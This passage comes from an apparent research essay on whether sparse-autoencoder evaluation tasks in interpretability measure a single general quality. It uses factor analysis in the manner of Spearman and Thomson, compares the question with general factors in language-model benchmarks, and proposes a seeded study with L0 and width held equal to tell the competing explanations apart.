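The first component explains a larger share of the variance than the 55% in the illustration. Dictionaries that score high on it do well on probing, SCR and TPP but badly on unlearning, and RAVEL scores are only weakly related to it, so it does not measure general quality. The average correlation among the five tasks is −0.07. A large first component suggests a general factor only if all the tasks load on it in the same direction.

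A single factor can't reproduce these correlations, even with negative loadings. TPP correlates positively with both probing (0.46) and RAVEL (0.30), but probing and RAVEL correlate negatively (−0.45). In a one-factor model, the product of the three pairwise correlations among any three tasks equals the product of their squared loadings, so it can't be negative. With only 12 dictionaries, though, the 0.30 could easily be due to chance.

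Both components also seem to correspond to choices that Ghosh and colleagues made when they built the panel. The first has the same pattern of signs as the effect of narrowing a dictionary, and the second has the same pattern as the effect of doubling L0. A factor analysis of dictionaries can therefore recover the settings used to train them.

### Strong correlations without a general factor

Even if all the correlations were positive and followed Spearman's pattern, a general factor would not be the only explanation. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed this with dice. Thomson and some students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, and each boy's score on one of ten "tests" was the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five of the ten. For example, one test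 used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{20 \times 21}} = 0.244$$

No factor was common to all ten tests, yet the dice scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor. The check should give a value near 1 when a general factor exists, and it averaged 1.04 on these scores. Thomson calculated that distinguishing this arrangement from one with a real general factor would require testing more than a thousand boys.

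In Thomson's later version, the mind has many independent elements, called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them. Suppose a dictionary's quality has 100 independent ingredients, which might include a clean latent for French, an accurate direction for gender, and a biology latent that stays inactive on ordinary text. If each task depends on a random 44 of them, with equal weight on each, any two tasks share about 19, and their expected correlation is 19/44, or 0.44. The first component of five such tasks would hold about 55% of the variance, as in the one-factor illustration.

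*Measuring mental capacity* fits both models to test scores and calls them "statistically indistinguishable". *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a research note, agrees that correlations can't separate them and tentatively suggests looking at the shape of the data instead. With fewer factors than tests, the scores apart from noise must lie on a flat surface with one dimension per factor, but with more bonds than tests they need not. Noise would blur the difference, and nobody appears to have tried this approach on dictionaries.

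Tredoux objects that Thomson only divided the general factor into parts and did not really remove it, since a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability. The division would still matter in practice for dictionaries, because improving a single general quality should help on every task, whereas a better French latent would help only on tasks that involve French. Thomson claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not prove that general ability exists, not that it was a fiction.

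Two tasks can also correlate strongly because of a shared cause other than quality. Zhang and Wang found that reconstruction has a rho of 0.768 with TPP and 0.971 with RAVEL. If the two tasks shared only reconstruction, the product rule would give them a correlation of about 0.75, assuming that the TPP figure, which includes Pythia dictionaries, holds for Gemma alone. A correlation that high could come from sparsity rather than from how well a dictionary separates concepts, because a higher L0 improves reconstruction and tends to raise both scores. Among Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries, whose L0 varies much less, the two tasks correlate at only 0.30.

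### The general factor in language-model benchmarks

Factor analyses of language models face the same difficulty, with much higher correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. The figure for people is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

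Much of this factor may reflect scale or progress. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) concludes that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that controlling for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In a three-factor model, this adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the variance shared across benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

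Krakauer explains why we should expect a general factor in language model benchmarks. People who take mental tests are a sample from a natural population, while language models are an engineered series in which each model is supposed to improve on the last. Later models therefore tend to score higher on every benchmark, which raises all the correlations. Developers also train on overlapping text and aim at known benchmarks. When Krakauer analysed models by period, the first component's share of variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% from September 2024. The last figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a decline.

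Earlier studies disagree even on the number of factors. Zhu describes one that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. Zhu attributes such differences partly to the rule for deciding how many factors to keep.

SAE panels are also engineered, but they have no comparable upward trend. Karvonen and colleagues gave all their dictionaries the same amount of training, and more latents or a higher L0 raised some scores and lowered others. This may be one reason dictionary tasks agree so much less than language-model benchmarks do. The tasks could agree more on a panel that mixed short and long training runs.

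A few bad dictionaries would also be enough to create a general factor. Suppose two tasks rank 12 working dictionaries in unrelated orders, with a rho of 0. If a researcher adds three broken dictionaries that come last on both tasks, in unrelated orders among themselves, rho rises to 0.48. With 12 broken ones, it rises to 0.75. In both cases, a working dictionary's rank on one task still doesn't help predict its rank on the other.

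A correlation in a representative sample of people estimates the correlation in the population, but dictionaries have no natural population to sample, so researchers must choose how many broken ones to include, or how many with an L0 of 640. The correlation across a panel of SAEs therefore describes the mixture of designs they chose, and another reasonable mixture could give a different result.

### What a negative correlation rules out

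A single quality factor can produce weak correlations if the scores are noisy or the dictionaries are similar, and both were true of Chanin's Matryoshka panel. If quality raises the scores on every task, all the loadings are positive, and so is the correlation the factor predicts between any two tasks, which is the product of their loadings. A reliably negative correlation therefore means that something besides quality also connects the two tasks. RAVEL and unlearning scores are reliably negatively correlated across SAEBench's Gemma dictionaries.

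A general factor could still exist underneath. Suppose that quality has a loading of 0.5 on both tasks, and that L0, unrelated to quality, has a correlation of 0.7 with RAVEL and −0.7 with unlearning. These figures are invented. Quality contributes 0.25 to the correlation between the tasks and L0 contributes −0.49, for a total of −0.24. A standard formula, which Spearman used in 1904, removes the effect of a third variable *v*:

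$$r_{tu\cdot v} = \frac{r_{tu} - r_{tv}\,r_{uv}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tv}^2)(1-r_{uv}^2)}}$$

Here it gives 0.25/0.51, or 0.49. Among dictionaries of equal L0, the two tasks would agree moderately well.

Spearman found a similar reversal in one group of subjects. Sharper senses seemed to go with lower intelligence. The correlation was −0.25, or −0.39 after correcting for measurement error. But intelligence ratings in the group rose with age while sensory sharpness fell, and removing the effect of age changed the correlation to +0.41. Spearman put little weight on the result because the group was so small, but it shows how large the effect of an unmatched variable can be.

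Whether to remove the effect of L0 depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher comparing architectures should remove it, since L0 can be set separately for each design. Someone who needs one dictionary for both RAVEL-style editing and unlearning should leave it in, because they have to pick a single L0. If the two tasks do best at different values, they face a tradeoff even if the tasks agree closely at any fixed L0.

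### Four ways to read the disagreement

The most optimistic reading is that dictionaries have one general quality and the tasks measure it badly. The best evidence is that when Chanin retrained the Matryoshka designs, most tests' results correlated about as weakly between training runs as they did with other tests' results. If noise is the whole explanation, averaging over enough seeds should raise all the correlations and make them positive. But independent noise can't explain the −0.87 correlation between TPP and unlearning, or why the two truth scores on artificial data are best at different levels of sparsity.

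A second possibility is that dictionaries have two main abilities, detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour. An SAE with a shuffled decoder has only the first, as did the near-perfect detectors that steered badly in AxBench. If this division explained the rankings, the four tasks that change activations (SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning) should agree better with one another than with probing.

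In Ghosh and colleagues' panel, the four tasks have a lower average correlation with one another (−0.17) than with probing (0.08). The same is true without unlearning, where the figures are 0.20 and 0.28. This may be because training fits the encoder and decoder together, so ordinary dictionaries may rarely have a good encoder and a bad decoder, or the reverse, even though a researcher can build one that does. Steering results might still differ from the rest, but the panel did not include steering.

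Zhang and Wang's framework suggests that good dictionaries must meet several requirements, and that each task depends on a different mixture of them. For example, RAVEL would depend mostly on reconstruction, and unlearning more on interpretability. Reconstruction and interpretability are negatively correlated (rho = −0.66), so tasks that depend on different ones should disagree. This explains a negative correlation between tasks without assuming that either is faulty. The framework is close to Thomson's model, but with a few named requirements instead of many unnamed factors.

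But the evidence for particular mixtures is thin. The joint score for reconstruction and interpretability has a rho of only 0.258 with probing, and the joint score for non-redundancy and interpretability has a rho of 0.248 with SAEBench's test for feature absorption. Each accounts for less than 7% of the variation in ranks. Zhang and Wang also describe their requirements as necessary but not sufficient for changing a model's behaviour, which also depends on how later layers use a latent. Their framework would have to account for this to predict steering.

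Work on a related problem, matching concepts between different models, gives some indirect support. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) separates several properties that researchers had treated as interchangeable, including being able to translate one model's activations into another's and having the same concepts active in both. Training for one of these two did not reliably produce the other. But an SAE trained for several of the properties together matched or beat specialised methods on the measures those methods were designed for. If dictionary tasks work the same way, a dictionary trained to meet all their different requirements could do well on most of the tasks.

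On the most sceptical reading, a dictionary is useful only for a particular purpose. It may have excellent latents for gender and poor ones for biology, with no overall level of quality. Zhang and Wang come close to this view when they explain unlearning by its dependence on a single subject. Zehavi and colleagues' success with SAEs trained specifically for forgetting particular authors also fits it. The fairly strong agreement between probing and SCR conflicts with at least the extreme form of this view, because the two tests share only some of their concepts.

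The four readings make different predictions for a study with little noise and with L0 and width held equal:

| Reading | Correlations between tasks | Two tasks that use the same concept |
|---|---|---|
| One quality, poorly measured | All positive, and higher than in existing panels | Agree no better than tasks that use different concepts |
| Detecting and changing as separate factors | High among tasks of the same kind, lower between kinds | Agree less if one detects the concept and the other changes it |
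| Several requirements | Follow from the requirements that each pair shares | Agree only if they depend on the same requirements |
| Usefulness relative to a purpose | Low, unless the tasks share concepts | Agree much better than tasks that use different concepts |

### A study that could tell them apart

Karvonen and colleagues' public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B would be a good starting point. Combining all seven architectures with the two larger widths and target L0 values of 40, 80, 160 and 320 gives 56 designs. Training each with two more seeds would bring the total to 168 dictionaries, fewer than they originally trained. For architectures that don't set L0 directly, the new runs could adjust the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reaches the target, and existing runs that missed the target would need retraining. Broken dictionaries would help establish the lowest meaningful score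 on each task but should be excluded from the correlations.

Three seeds are enough only if the designs differ clearly. If rankings from two seeds correlate at *r*, the expected reliability of an average over *k* seeds is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With an *r* of 0.6, averaging over three seeds gives a reliability of 0.82. With the 0.20 that Chanin found for RAVEL among similar Matryoshka designs, three seeds give 0.43, and reaching 0.8 would take 16. A study of small variations on one architecture would therefore need far more seeds than a study of different architectures.

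The tasks should include probing, concept removal, RAVEL, unlearning and steering. To separate the effects of task and concept, the study could choose 20 concepts, such as French, gender and baseball, and use each for probing, removal and steering. It could then compare correlations between scores that share a concept with correlations between scores that share a task. Psychologists have used crossed designs like this since 1959. Using the same concepts for every SAE would also fix a weakness of existing steering scores, which are based on a different random list of concepts for each SAE.

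Unlearning tests should cover more subjects than hazardous biology. Gemma 2 2B contains too little knowledge of the other hazardous subjects, but researchers could test the removal of harmless knowledge, such as US history. Removal tests should also switch off only as many latents as each dictionary needs to represent the concept.

Steering would be the slowest part. Wang, Hu and colleagues took about 15 hours per 100 latents. At that rate, 20 concepts would take three hours per SAE, or about 500 hours for all 168.

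The main analysis would rank the seven architectures on each task within each of the eight combinations of L0 and width, correlate the rankings between tasks, and average the correlations across combinations. For two unrelated tasks, this average would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the analysis would usually detect a true correlation of 0.4 or −0.4. Repeating the analysis without matching L0 would show how much of the agreement or disagreement between tasks comes from sparsity.

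It would also help to correlate one task's scores on the first seed with another task's scores on the second. A lucky training run can raise a dictionary's scores on both tasks, but it can't affect a dictionary trained separately. If two tasks' scores correlated within a seed but not across seeds, the correlation would come from chance differences between training runs and would be little evidence about which design is better.

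Factor analysis needs more than one score per task. Five scores give only ten correlations, and a two-factor model has nine adjustable numbers, so it would fit almost any data. Splitting each task's concepts into two halves gives ten scores and 45 correlations, against 19 adjustable numbers, so a wrong two-factor model can fail to fit.

Zhu's results show why the study should test predictions as well as count factors. A common rule, which keeps only factors larger than those random data of the same size would usually produce, kept one factor for the 12 language-model benchmarks. But three factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77% on the four benchmarks of economically useful work. The advantage held for linear prediction methods and reversed for methods based on decision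 trees. The study could run a similar test on dictionaries by predicting steering scores from the other four tasks, once using their average and once using two factors. It should hold out all three seeds of a design together, because otherwise near-copies of a dictionary would help predict its score. Like Zhu, the researchers should fix their thresholds before looking at the results.

None of this would distinguish a single general quality from Thomson's many overlapping ingredients, because both produce the same correlations. An experiment that changes the training could distinguish them. If a change improves general quality and nothing else, each task's score should rise in proportion to its loading, so a task with a loading of 0.9 should gain 1.5 times as many standard deviations as one with a loading of 0.6. Karvonen's fine-tuning of ReLU SAEs does not fit that pattern, since probing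 scores rose while SCR fell. This result still needs a controlled repeat, which the study's 24 ReLU dictionaries would allow.
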